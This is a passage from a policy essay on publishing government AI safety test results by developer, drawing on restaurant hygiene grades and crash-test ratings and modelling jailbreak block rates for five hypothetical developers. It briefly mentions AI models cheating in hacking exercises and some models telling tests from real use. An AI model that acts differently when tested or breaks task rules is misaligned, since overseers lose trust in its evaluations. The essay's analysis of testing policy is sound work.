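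Most individual users probably won't read a table of jailbreak times when choosing a model. A company that gives an AI agent access to its systems has more reason to, because it will suffer some of the damage if the agent exceeds its instructions. It could use figures such as AISI's cheating rates. Published results would also help after an accident. Londoño (2026) points out in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that a company using a model needs to know whether a failure came from its own set-up or from the model.

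Governments are large customers too, and could require a minimum test result from bidders. A defence ministry might get results confidentially, but a school district or town council would probably have to rely on published ones. Publication would also let a losing bidder check whether the government had applied its own standard.

Insurers could use named test results to set premiums. Akerlof used insurance as another example of the lemons problem. An insurer that can't tell which applicants are high risks has to charge everyone a premium based on the average risk. The lower-risk applicants then drop out, the average risk rises and so does the premium. An insurer covering businesses against AI failures would face the same problem if it couldn't tell safer models from riskier ones. With named results, it could offer a discount for using a safer model, if the scores proved to predict claims.

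The selection argument is weakest for some of the worst harms. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the victims are usually not the people who chose the model. Customers may prefer a model with looser safeguards because it refuses fewer legitimate requests. They are therefore more likely to reward good results on behaviour tests, which often measure harm to the user, than on safeguard tests. Publishing safeguard results would have to influence developers mainly through their reputations, or through insurers and courts if they made companies pay for harm to others.

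### What happened when restaurants posted their grades

For years, the standard evidence that publication works came from Los Angeles County. Health inspectors there had long scored restaurants' hygiene, but customers didn't see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade in the window, with an A for scores of 90 or more and a B for scores in the 80s. The inspections stayed much the same, so researchers could study the effect of making the results public.

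*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

Admissions could have fallen only because customers moved to cleaner restaurants. To check, Jin and Leslie used tax data to measure how much business had shifted from lower-scoring to higher-scoring restaurants. Admissions had fallen by more than this shift could explain, so they concluded that restaurants had also become cleaner, and both of Berwick's routes appeared to be working.

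Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that supporters cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had believed the finding too. They were planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles evidence to find out why the effect had been so clear there.

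The original study used admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before grade cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. They also fell in neighbouring counties that had never introduced grade cards, and when Ho and colleagues applied the original method there, it showed a similar benefit.

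They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that food-related illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food-related illnesses were actually falling there while other digestive disorders were rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the original model gave a drop of about 24%, while the corrected model gave a rise of about 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

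Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. But that can't explain the decline before 1998. The outbreak seems the better explanation because it accounts for both that decline and the similar pattern in those counties.

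Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the loss of the illness result also weakens the finding on scores. Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might rise because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money, and the fall in illness was their main evidence against this. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), which studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason for concern, because it found that New York's inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

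The evidence that customers respond is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores in San Francisco, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning became less likely to get a second one. Presentation evidently matters a lot, so a table of AI results deep inside a government report might have little effect.

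Evidence from Los Angeles also offers some support for a milder policy of voluntary disclosure. Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, so restaurants there received a grade but could choose whether to display it. Their scores improved almost as much as those of restaurants that had to display theirs. An AI authority could likewise test every developer the same way and let each decide whether to release its grade. Jin and Leslie warned against relying too heavily on this result, because the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

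Leslie himself doubted that the lesson would carry over to every industry. Customers want different things from a health insurer, he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), and insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even where the criteria didn't suit them. AI has both problems, and the effect on harm would also be harder to measure. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 relevant hospital admissions a year, and researchers still disagreed 20 years later about whether the cards had reduced them. The disasters that AI testers most want to prevent are much rarer, so an authority that published a table could see within months whether scores were rising, but might never be able to show that harm had fallen.

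### The public's claim to the results

Another argument for publication is public accountability, which doesn't depend on markets. Taxpayers pay for government testing, and the public lives with the consequences if a dangerous model is released. Voters can't judge whether officials are protecting them without knowing what the officials found.

People with different politics have made versions of this argument. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the White House framework keeps its criteria and results secret. He argues that a secret evaluation can't give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, as it is supposed to. Hatheway wants independent institutes at universities or nonprofits to test models and publish their methods and results. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition of more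 than 25 groups has asked the White House to publish its framework, arguing that secrecy favours the big companies that have seen it. In a letter released by his office, Senator Budd asked CAISI to publish where possible, partly because open findings are valuable to other researchers (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

None of them asked for a ranking of developers, and explicit proposals for one are rare. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) probably comes closest. It begins with the history of car safety and warns that regulators will continue to lag behind without an independent auditing body.

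Still, Londoño's complaint supports publishing comparative results. He worries that people will suspect favouritism whenever the government approves one company's model or restricts another's, as it did with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Publishing only the restricted model's results wouldn't settle whether the government had shown favouritism, because outsiders would also need to know how competing models did on the same tests. If a competitor's model had done just as badly and stayed on sale, officials would have to explain why.

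This argument doesn't require regulators to publish everything. Londoño accepts that some details could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and would keep those secret through specific restrictions. He sees no such reason to hide the evaluation criteria or the definition of a "covered model".

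## The case for keeping results confidential or publishing only part

Full confidentiality means withholding the scores as well as the technical details. The best argument for it is that testers learn much of what they know from developers, who may share less if the results could embarrass them.

### What testers learn in private

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes what the British testers need. They want a "helpful-only" version of the model as well as the one that will go on sale, and they want to be able to switch the safeguards on and off and train the model further. They also want the results of the company's own tests and regular conversations with the staff who know the model best. For a closed model, only the developer can supply these things.

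UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute's testers tools and details of their safeguards that they had not made public. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow the companies to hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

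Suppose an engineer at an AI company suspects that its filter misses a harmful request when a user spreads it over several messages. If test results are confidential, she has every reason to tell the testers, who can confirm the problem so that the company can fix it. If the results go into a public ranking, telling the testers could move her company from second place to fourth, and a competitor with the same weakness would do better by keeping quiet. The ranking would then partly measure how little each company had told the testers, so publication could make the scores less accurate and leave more faults undiscovered. Nuclear operators, airlines and banks share some safety information in confidence for similar reasons.

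An authority could keep this joint work private and run a separate public test on models already on sale. That answers much of the argument for confidentiality, but the companies would have to trust the private team not to tell the public team what it had learned. A test without the developer's help would probably also miss some faults. The authority might then publish five reassuring scores while some of its staff knew of faults that the public test had missed.

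Publishing comparative results could make it harder for testers to keep their methods secret. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, and it wants to tell companies enough to fix their models without revealing its full methods. A developer that knew the questions could game the test. But a company that came last in a public ranking would have good grounds for demanding to see the questions, and a regulator that refused would struggle to defend its ranking.

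### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Hardly anyone wants to publish working jailbreaks or instructions for making weapons, but it is harder to decide whether a score alone is dangerous too. According to a news story reposted in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), an unnamed US official said that part of the goal of seeing models early was to let intelligence agencies "study and exploit the tools" before Russia and China knew what the models could do. By that reasoning, even a hacking score published without the method is sensitive, because a foreign government could learn from it that the skill exists and whose model has it.

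The official was explaining early access, though, not secrecy about results. The advantage also shrinks once a model is on sale and other governments can test it themselves, so this is a better argument for delaying publication than for never publishing. Nor is the argument purely about public safety, since an agency that plans to use a model's hacking skills has its own reasons for keeping them secret.

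A score may also be hard to interpret without the sensitive material behind it. To judge whether a result matters, testers map the steps by which a model could contribute to real harm. UK AISI notes that this often requires highly sensitive information about those steps and the people who might take them. If an authority published the score without the explanation, readers would have to guess how serious the risk is.

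Governments have not consistently applied the argument that some results are too dangerous to publish. Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Department from a Democratic congressman, quotes the British and American testers' finding that the guardrails on China's Kimi K3 do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". An attacker could use that information, but the testers evidently thought the public should have it. Officials who think the same kind of finding about an American model is too dangerous to publish should explain why the two cases differ.

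### Rankings as endorsements

UK AISI considered the science too young for independent tests to serve as "certification", meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. A ranking doesn't offer that assurance, but many people would think first place did, especially if a government had awarded it. The winner would probably quote the ranking in its advertising and leave out the caveats. If someone then used its model in an attack, the company could point out that the government had rated it the safest. Officials might also hesitate to restrict a model they had recently placed first.

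Keeping results confidential doesn't entirely avoid this problem. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of models. But if a company releases a model after up to 30 days of government testing, customers may well assume that the model passed, even though the government never endorsed it and published no caveats.

### The reasons officials have given

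American officials have made these arguments only in part. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to "new national security considerations" but doesn't explain why the results of its hacking tests need to be secret. It does attach conditions to the government's access to unreleased models, including confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and nondisclosure, which is much the same bargain defenders of confidentiality describe.

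The administration has kept its voluntary framework for vetting models private, although the order did not classify it. A White House official told Axios that the administration wasn't "going to broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Fortune could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else. Semafor offered another possible explanation, that the government doesn't have much to hide yet.

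Officials have said even less about why CAISI's reports were halted, and their public defence of confidentiality is considerably weaker than the case for it. Gizmodo reported that a White House spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department for its "specific justifications" for blocking the reports. In November, ABC News reported that the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit.

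Developers' public statements are mostly about access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI noted that it was among the first companies to enter voluntary agreements with the institutes. It has also called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state could fully match federal expertise, resources and access. That view is compatible with either publishing the results or keeping them confidential.

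### Five developers and one test

Budd accepted that advanced models raise security problems, including the theft of American technology by adversaries, but still wanted CAISI to publish what it could. An authority that agreed with him would have to decide which part to publish, and much would depend on that choice.

An authority tests the safeguards of models from five developers. It makes 400 attempts to jailbreak each model and records the share that the model blocks, so a higher score means a safer model.

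| Developer | Attacks blocked | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 96% | ±2 |
| Birch | 94% | ±2 |
| Cedar | 89% | ±3 |
| Dogwood | 87% | ±3 |
| Elm | 72% | ±4 |

The margins show roughly how far each score could be off by chance, assuming the attempts are independent. Ash and Birch are too close to rank, and so are Cedar and Dogwood. The gap between Birch and Cedar is probably real, and Elm is clearly last.

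The authority tells each developer its own score. The next table shows what three other readers would learn from each form of publication: a company buying a model, an attacker looking for one to misuse, and Cedar, which wants to know how its competitors did.

| What the authority publishes | The buyer learns | The attacker learns | Cedar learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, with names | Elm is much weaker than the rest | Try Elm first | Every competitor's score |
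| Scores without names | One of the five is much weaker | A weak model exists | It came third |
| Industry trends: average up from 80% to 88%, best score 96% | Safeguards are improving | Jailbreaking is getting harder | It is seven points behind the leader |
| Grades: A from 90%, B from 80%, C below that | Ash and Birch get an A, Elm a C | Try Elm first | Which competitors scored above 90% |
| Pass or fail, with a minimum of 85% | Only Elm fails | Try Elm first | Only Elm is below 85% |
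| Scores after Elm has fixed its model | All five block at least 87% | There is no easy target | Elm has caught up |
| These scores, but no capability results | Elm is easiest to jailbreak | The same, but not how useful its answers would be | Nothing about competitors' capabilities |
| Full results, to vetted researchers only | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless someone leaks them | Nothing, unless someone leaks them |

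In every version, anything that warns a buyer off Elm's current model also tells an attacker where to start.

### Results without names

If the authority published the scores without names, everyone could still see how much the models differ. A legislator would learn that one developer is far behind the others and that 96% is achievable, and researchers could study the spread of scores.

The main objection is that unnamed results put no pressure on any particular firm. Elm knows that it came last, but its customers don't. This is the lemons problem again, because buyers would treat all five firms as if each had scored 88%.

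Naming the participants without matching them to their scores, as GAO did, spreads the blame across all of them. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, could report only that the guardrails on all four products had failed.

An authority could restore some pressure on developers by letting them identify their own scores. It would only need to confirm that each claim was true. Unravelling would be more likely here than with ordinary voluntary disclosure, because all five developers took the same test and the public already knows that someone did badly. Once the other four had claimed their scores, everyone would know that the 72% was Elm's, and the anonymity would serve little purpose.

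Anonymity gives only limited protection against attackers. Someone whose attacks were as good as the testers' could make 25 attempts on each model and expect about seven successes against Elm, three against Dogwood and one against Ash. Withholding the names would mainly hinder people who couldn't run a small test of their own.

Publishing only trends reveals even less. Trends help a government decide whether safeguards are keeping pace with what models can do, and it can publish them without upsetting any company. The objection to them is similar but stronger, because buyers can't use them to choose a model and they may not reveal that a developer is getting worse. If Elm's score fell by 12 points and each of the other four rose by three, the average wouldn't change. A chart of the best score would leave Elm out altogether.

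### Grades and minimum standards

Broad grades restore the pressure on Elm without prompting arguments over whether Ash is really better than Birch. They are also easy to understand. In the example, they match the differences the test can detect because the cutoffs happen to fall in convenient places.

The main objection to grades is that they exaggerate small differences near a cutoff. Cedar gets a B for 89%. If its model blocks exactly 89% of such attacks in the long run, chance alone would give it an A in about three out of ten repeat tests. Cedar might lose customers over a difference of four blocked attacks out of 400. It would also have a strong incentive to gain that one percentage point in whatever way was easiest, and then little incentive to improve further.

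Publishing only a pass or fail against a minimum standard reveals even less. It singles out Elm, and the other four can advertise only that they passed. This suits an authority that wants to remove the worst models from the market and is not concerned with which is best.

But a minimum standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. Elm has to improve by 13 points, while Ash's score could fall by ten and still pass. If strong safeguards are expensive or annoy customers, some developers would probably weaken them. Raising the minimum to 90% would put pressure on Cedar and Dogwood, but the authority would then publicly give three of the five developers a failing grade.

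Chance can also affect whether a developer passes. Dogwood scored 87%, above the 85% minimum, but if that is its true rate, it would fall below the minimum in about one repeat test in ten. The authority could require a developer's whole margin of error to lie above the minimum. Dogwood's runs from 84% to 90%, so it wouldn't yet pass. Four times as many attempts would halve the margin, and Dogwood would then pass if its score stayed at 87%.

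A pass is also closer than any other form of result to the certification that AISI thought premature. A failure can be just as hard to interpret if the authority keeps the test secret. When the US government's directive forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, the public learned that the model had in effect failed. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that officials were worried users could get round its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but few specifics were public.

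### Waiting for a fix

An authority can also keep a weakness secret until the developer has fixed it. The White House order sets up a similar arrangement for ordinary software, a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and confirm vulnerabilities, then coordinate the release of patches.

In the example, the authority privately tells Elm about its 72% score. Elm improves its filters, and in a second test its model blocks 91%. The authority then publishes all five scores. An attacker who reads the table gets no useful tip, and the other four developers keep their results.

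But if the table shows only the new score, Elm appears level with Cedar, and its customers never learn that they were using a much weaker product a few months earlier. The authority could publish both of Elm's scores. The old score would no longer be much use to an attacker, but it would still embarrass Elm. Of the forms of partial publication, this one comes closest to pressuring a developer without helping attackers.

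The main objection is that the slowest developer controls the timetable. If Elm takes a year to fix its model, its customers don't learn about the weakness for a year. Security researchers who find software flaws often set a deadline, then publish whether or not the maker has acted. A deadline works only if the authority is prepared to publish a weakness that still exists. The authority would also need new attacks for the second test, since Elm's fix might block little beyond the original 400.

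### Leaving out capabilities, or most readers

An authority could publish the results of safeguard tests in full but keep the results of capability tests confidential. Buyers would learn how well each developer's safeguards work, and the authority would avoid publicizing which model is most capable of hacking. Developers could also hand over versions without safeguards for testing without worrying that the authority would publish the results in a comparison table.

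One objection to publishing only the safeguard results is that weak safeguards matter less on a model that can't do much harm. Suppose that in a confidential capability test without safeguards, Elm's model gives working answers to 10% of dangerous requests and Birch's to 80%. Attacks get past Elm's safeguards 28% of the time and past Birch's 6% of the time. If the two rates are independent, an attempt on Elm's model produces a working answer about 2.8% of the time (28% of 10%), and an attempt on Birch's about 4.8% of the time (6% of 80%). The published table would rank Birch far ahead of Elm, although Birch's model is more dangerous.

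Finally, the authority could give the full results to a small group of vetted researchers. The White House order allows for something like this, since it directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The researchers could check whether the gap between Birch and Cedar was real, or combine the safeguard and capability results to find that Birch's model was the more dangerous. They could then tell the public whether the authority's conclusions were sound without releasing the scores.

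The public would have to trust both the researchers and the officials who chose them. A researcher who criticised the authority might not get the next set of results, and a company could complain if a competitor's academic partners were on the list of recipients. Buyers would benefit only indirectly, if at all. Adding insurers to the list would help them, because premiums would reflect the results. But Elm's result wouldn't stay confidential for long once its customers started comparing quotes.

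## What crash-test ratings did to car safety

An authority that published AI developers' safety scores by name would be following the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car regulator. Since the late 1970s, NHTSA has crashed new models into a wall at a set speed and published each one's results. American insurers and a European association later started their own programmes, so researchers can check the ratings against decades of real crashes.

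### From a wrecked car to a rating

NHTSA also writes the legal safety standards for American cars, but it runs its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) separately from them. The NHTSA report *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) describes the original test. A car carrying two belted dummies hits a barrier at 35 miles an hour, 5 more than in the legal test. Sensors measure the impact on each dummy's head, the deceleration of its chest and the load on its thighs. The legal test sets a limit for each of these, such as 60 g for the chest. NCAP has no pass mark, so a car that does badly at the higher speed can still be sold, but its poor score is published. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains that from model year 1994 the agency converted the measurements into stars, based on the estimated probability of injury.

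The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. In its first test, only 40% of the car's width hit the barrier, which is harder on the structure than a full-width crash. Engineers look at how far the wreckage pushes into the cabin, what the dummy's sensors record and how the dummy moves, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. They put greasepaint on the dummy's head and knees to see what it struck, because a near miss for the dummy could injure a taller person. IIHS then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

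Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997. Until then, European carmakers only had to pass basic legal tests, whose results stayed private, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Euro NCAP is an association under Belgian law, not a regulator. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) lists its members as governments, motoring clubs, a consumer federation and an insurers' research centre. In Euro NCAP's early years, a car could earn up to 16 points in a frontal crash test and 18 in a side crash test. Each star covered a band of eight points, so going from 23 points to 24 raised a car from three stars to four.

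### Whether people survive more often in better-rated cars

Death rates by model don't show how well each car protects people in a crash, because the drivers differ too much. In the late 1980s, about 520 people a year died per million registered Chevrolet Corvettes, against 60 per million for one Volvo model, but nobody thinks the Corvette was nine times as dangerous in the same crash. The Chevrolet Nova and the Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's death rate was about a third higher, even after adjustment for drivers' age and sex.

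Kahane got round this by studying head-on collisions. Both cars are in the same crash, and at the moment of impact it hardly matters which driver had been speeding. He found 396 fatal ones in which both drivers wore belts and NCAP had tested both models, or near-identical ones. In 125 of these, one model had recorded more than 56 g on the dummy's chest and the other had recorded less. From the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes, he expected 68.2 deaths in the worse cars and 77.6 in the better ones. The actual numbers were 80 and 74. Relative to expectations, drivers of the better cars were 19% less likely to die:

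1 − (74 ÷ 80) ÷ (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 0.19

When the score combined results for the head, chest and thighs, the difference was 20–25%. Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptionally good scores and cars with average ones, so the ratings were better at identifying bad cars than excellent ones. He also warned that an individual model could do better or worse on the road than its score suggested.

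*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) used Swedish police reports of two-car crashes. For each star rating, it divided the number of drivers severely injured or killed in the rated cars by the same count for the cars they collided with. A lower ratio means a safer car.

| Euro NCAP rating | Drivers severely injured or killed in these cars | In the other cars | Ratio |
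|---|---|---|---|
| None | 754 | 816 | 0.92 |
| Two stars | 135 | 146 | 0.92 |
| Three stars | 127 | 208 | 0.61 |
| Four stars | 31 | 48 | 0.65 |

Researchers concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer. Weight accounted for some of the difference, because the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star ones, and the heavier car in a collision protects its driver better. After adjusting for weight, the ratios for two, three and four stars were 0.89, 0.75 and 0.70. The risk of minor injury did not clearly differ by star rating.

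Vehicles with better IIHS ratings also tend to have lower driver death rates, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) examined head-on crashes between vehicles rated good and vehicles rated poor. The odds of the driver dying were 74% lower in the vehicle rated good, but the margin of error ran from 28% to 91%. In a wider set of two-vehicle crashes, the difference was 34% and could have been due to chance. IIHS now estimates a 46% difference for head-on crashes, based on 14 years of data.

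### Whether publication caused the improvement

Cars improved a great deal on the published tests, and deaths fell at about the same time. Kahane compared three generations of American cars, setting the average risk of death in a head-on collision at 100:

| Model years | Cars with a poor combined score | Risk of death in a head-on collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | 49% | 119 |
| 1983–86 | 14% | 95 |
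| 1987–91 | 9% | 91 |

He did not attribute the whole fall to NCAP, because the government had also begun to require airbags or automatic belts and he couldn't separate the two causes statistically.

In Europe, it is also hard to separate the effect of ratings from that of legal standards. New legal crash tests took effect there in October 1998, 20 months after Euro NCAP's first results, and both sets of tests drew on the same research. Ward, in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, credits the legal standards with halving deaths among car occupants in the EU. The AA, a British motoring organisation that helped to found Euro NCAP, credits the ratings with helping to save more than 78,000 lives in its *20 years of Euro NCAP*. Many of the same survivors are presumably included in both figures.

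The most specific claim comes from IIHS, which estimates that carmakers' responses to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024 (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*). It calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars with a good rating had never risen from its starting level.

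Suppose 1,000 people die in a year in the kind of crash that a test covers. Cars with a good rating are 20% safer than the rest, and their share has grown from 10% to 90%. By this method, the test saved about 195 lives. If laws and ordinary engineering would have raised the share to 50% anyway, it saved only about 98. The researchers tried to limit this error by leaving out cars without certain safety equipment, such as airbags. They acknowledge that NHTSA, when counting lives saved, credits ratings only for NCAP's first few years, because later improvements overlapped with technologies it had already counted. IIHS was also evaluating its own tests.

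The best evidence that publishing ratings changed cars comes from a test that some carmakers gamed. In 2012 IIHS introduced the "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. It imitates clipping a tree or a pole with the front corner. At first about 10% of vehicles got a good rating and 40% a poor one. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

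IIHS then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three of the others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's door opened, and the wreckage pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side. Two models looked the same on both sides but were much weaker on the passenger's. IIHS suspects their makers had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side only.

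This is better evidence of cause than the death statistics, because a new law or a better grade of steel would probably have strengthened both sides, whereas the rating gave carmakers a reason to strengthen only one. IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. It pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so global models had to be strong on both sides.

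The driver-side improvements were worth having. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of vehicles with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. IIHS had encouraged makers to improve the driver's side first if that was quicker, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* reproduces a statement in which Toyota gave much the same explanation and said it was strengthening both sides on its new designs, starting with the 2016 Prius. IIHS took about five years to notice the gap between the two sides and start rating the passenger's side, which it did in 2017. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars got a good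 rating. By 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested did well on both sides.

### Why carmakers cared

A bad rating probably hastened the end of the Rover 100, a small British car that was already near the end of its life, though people often cite it as proof that a bad rating can kill a product. In Euro NCAP's first results, it got one star out of four, while its six competitors got two or three. Sales "tanked" and Rover withdrew the car six months later, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, but Honest John's *Rover 100 ends* (1997) dates the end of production to 23 December 1997, ten months after the results. The design was old and sales were already falling behind, according to LRO's *Did you know how the Rover 100 was killed off*.

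Good ratings seem to increase car sales. In 2012 the Volvo S60 was one of only two cars in its class to do well in the first small overlap tests. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more of them the following week, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013). The next year, dealers reported a 14% rise for a Subaru with a good rating and a 2% fall for a Jeep with a poor one. These figures come from a survey of dealers and cover periods too short to show whether the effect lasted.

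*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race* (Duong and Scott, 2025) finds that a "Top Safety Pick" award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) raised demand for a model by about 11%. For a typical model, that means going from 0.6% of the market to nearly 0.67%. IIHS gives the award to vehicles that do well enough across its tests, but it changes the requirements from year to year, so the same results can win in one year and not in another. This let Duong and Scott compare sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019 while holding test results constant, which separated the effect of the award from the effect of the car's quality. Some of the increase came from advertising, because makers and dealers promote the award once they have it.

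Buyers reward protection for themselves, though, and carmakers were much slower to protect other people. Euro NCAP also rated how badly each car would injure a pedestrian, and in the first round no model got more than two stars for this. Occupant ratings then climbed quickly while pedestrian ratings barely moved. Van Ratingen and colleagues, several of whom worked for Euro NCAP or its members, say carmakers were unwilling to invest in safer front ends. No car got four stars for pedestrian protection until 2005. Such designs remained uncommon until 2009, when the EU adopted a new regulation and Euro NCAP merged its separate ratings into one. Since then a car has needed a decent pedestrian score to get five stars, so buyers who want a top-rated car for their own safety also pay for pedestrian protection.

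An AI authority could likewise publish a combined grade that requires a minimum score both for preventing damage to customers' files and for preventing misuse by strangers. Customers have more reason to care about their own files, but the combined grade would give developers a commercial reason to improve both.

Frontal crash ratings ignore a car's weight, and Duong and Scott found that leaving it out may serve the public better than including it would. Heavier cars protect their occupants better but endanger everyone else. Studies that Duong and Scott cite found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. If ratings rewarded weight, buyers would choose heavier cars, which would make other people want heavier cars too. Duong and Scott estimate that for every 100 pounds the average vehicle gained, buyers would respond by choosing vehicles another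 7 pounds heavier.

### Designing for the test

Carmakers also found smaller gaps in the tests. Euro NCAP's dummies sit in a fixed position, so their knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, and manufacturers made those areas safe. In real crashes, people's knees can hit almost any part of the dashboard within reach, and the untested parts often had hard structures behind them. Euro NCAP began to inspect the whole area that knees could reach and deduct points for hazards.

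Volkswagen went much further, in a test of pollution rather than safety. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, although nobody programmed them to.

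Crash testers have strict rules against specially prepared cars. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires test cars to come from normal production and be selected at random. If inspectors find what looks like a prototype part, the car is tested again, and the maker's next two models face a stricter selection. These rules would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because its test cars were the same as the ones it sold. Researchers caught it by measuring the cars' emissions in conditions that the software didn't recognize as a test.

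### When every car gets five stars

European carmakers said that nobody could build a car that earned four stars from Euro NCAP. Volvo built one five months later, according to the AA, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars. By 2007 so many cars had five stars that the rating no longer helped buyers to choose, and journalists were losing interest. Euro NCAP overhauled the system in 2009 and now raises its requirements every three years, according to its *Car safety testing*.

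IIHS has had the same experience with nearly every test. When it started side-impact tests in 2003, about one vehicle in five got a good rating. Once nearly all vehicles were rated good, it introduced a version with 82% more crash energy. It dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 because virtually every vehicle passed and the legal requirement was almost as strict. When it tightened its award criteria one year, the number of top winners fell from 65 to 28, according to The Truth About Cars' *Safety Dance*.

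Making the tests harder keeps pressure on carmakers, but it also makes ratings from different years hard to compare. A car rated five stars in 2008 met a lower standard than one rated five stars in 2026. A harder test is also useful only if it measures something that still hurts people. IIHS used accident records to find what its older test had missed. It chose the small overlap crash because similar crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older test.

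### What AI testers have and lack

Crash-test ratings worked because the tests use a dummy and a barrier to simulate a known harm, the results can be checked against real crashes, car designs change slowly, and testers can buy the cars they test. AI testing only partly meets these conditions.

Car testers know what harm they are trying to prevent. Some AI behaviour tests measure something fairly close to the harm they are meant to prevent. When AISI counts how often a model breaks the rules of a hacking exercise, it is measuring the kind of failure that could affect a customer. A test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is much further from the harm, and there is no record of such attacks to show what score is dangerous. Unlike a car hitting a barrier, a model also faces people who look for its weakest point so they can jailbreak it.

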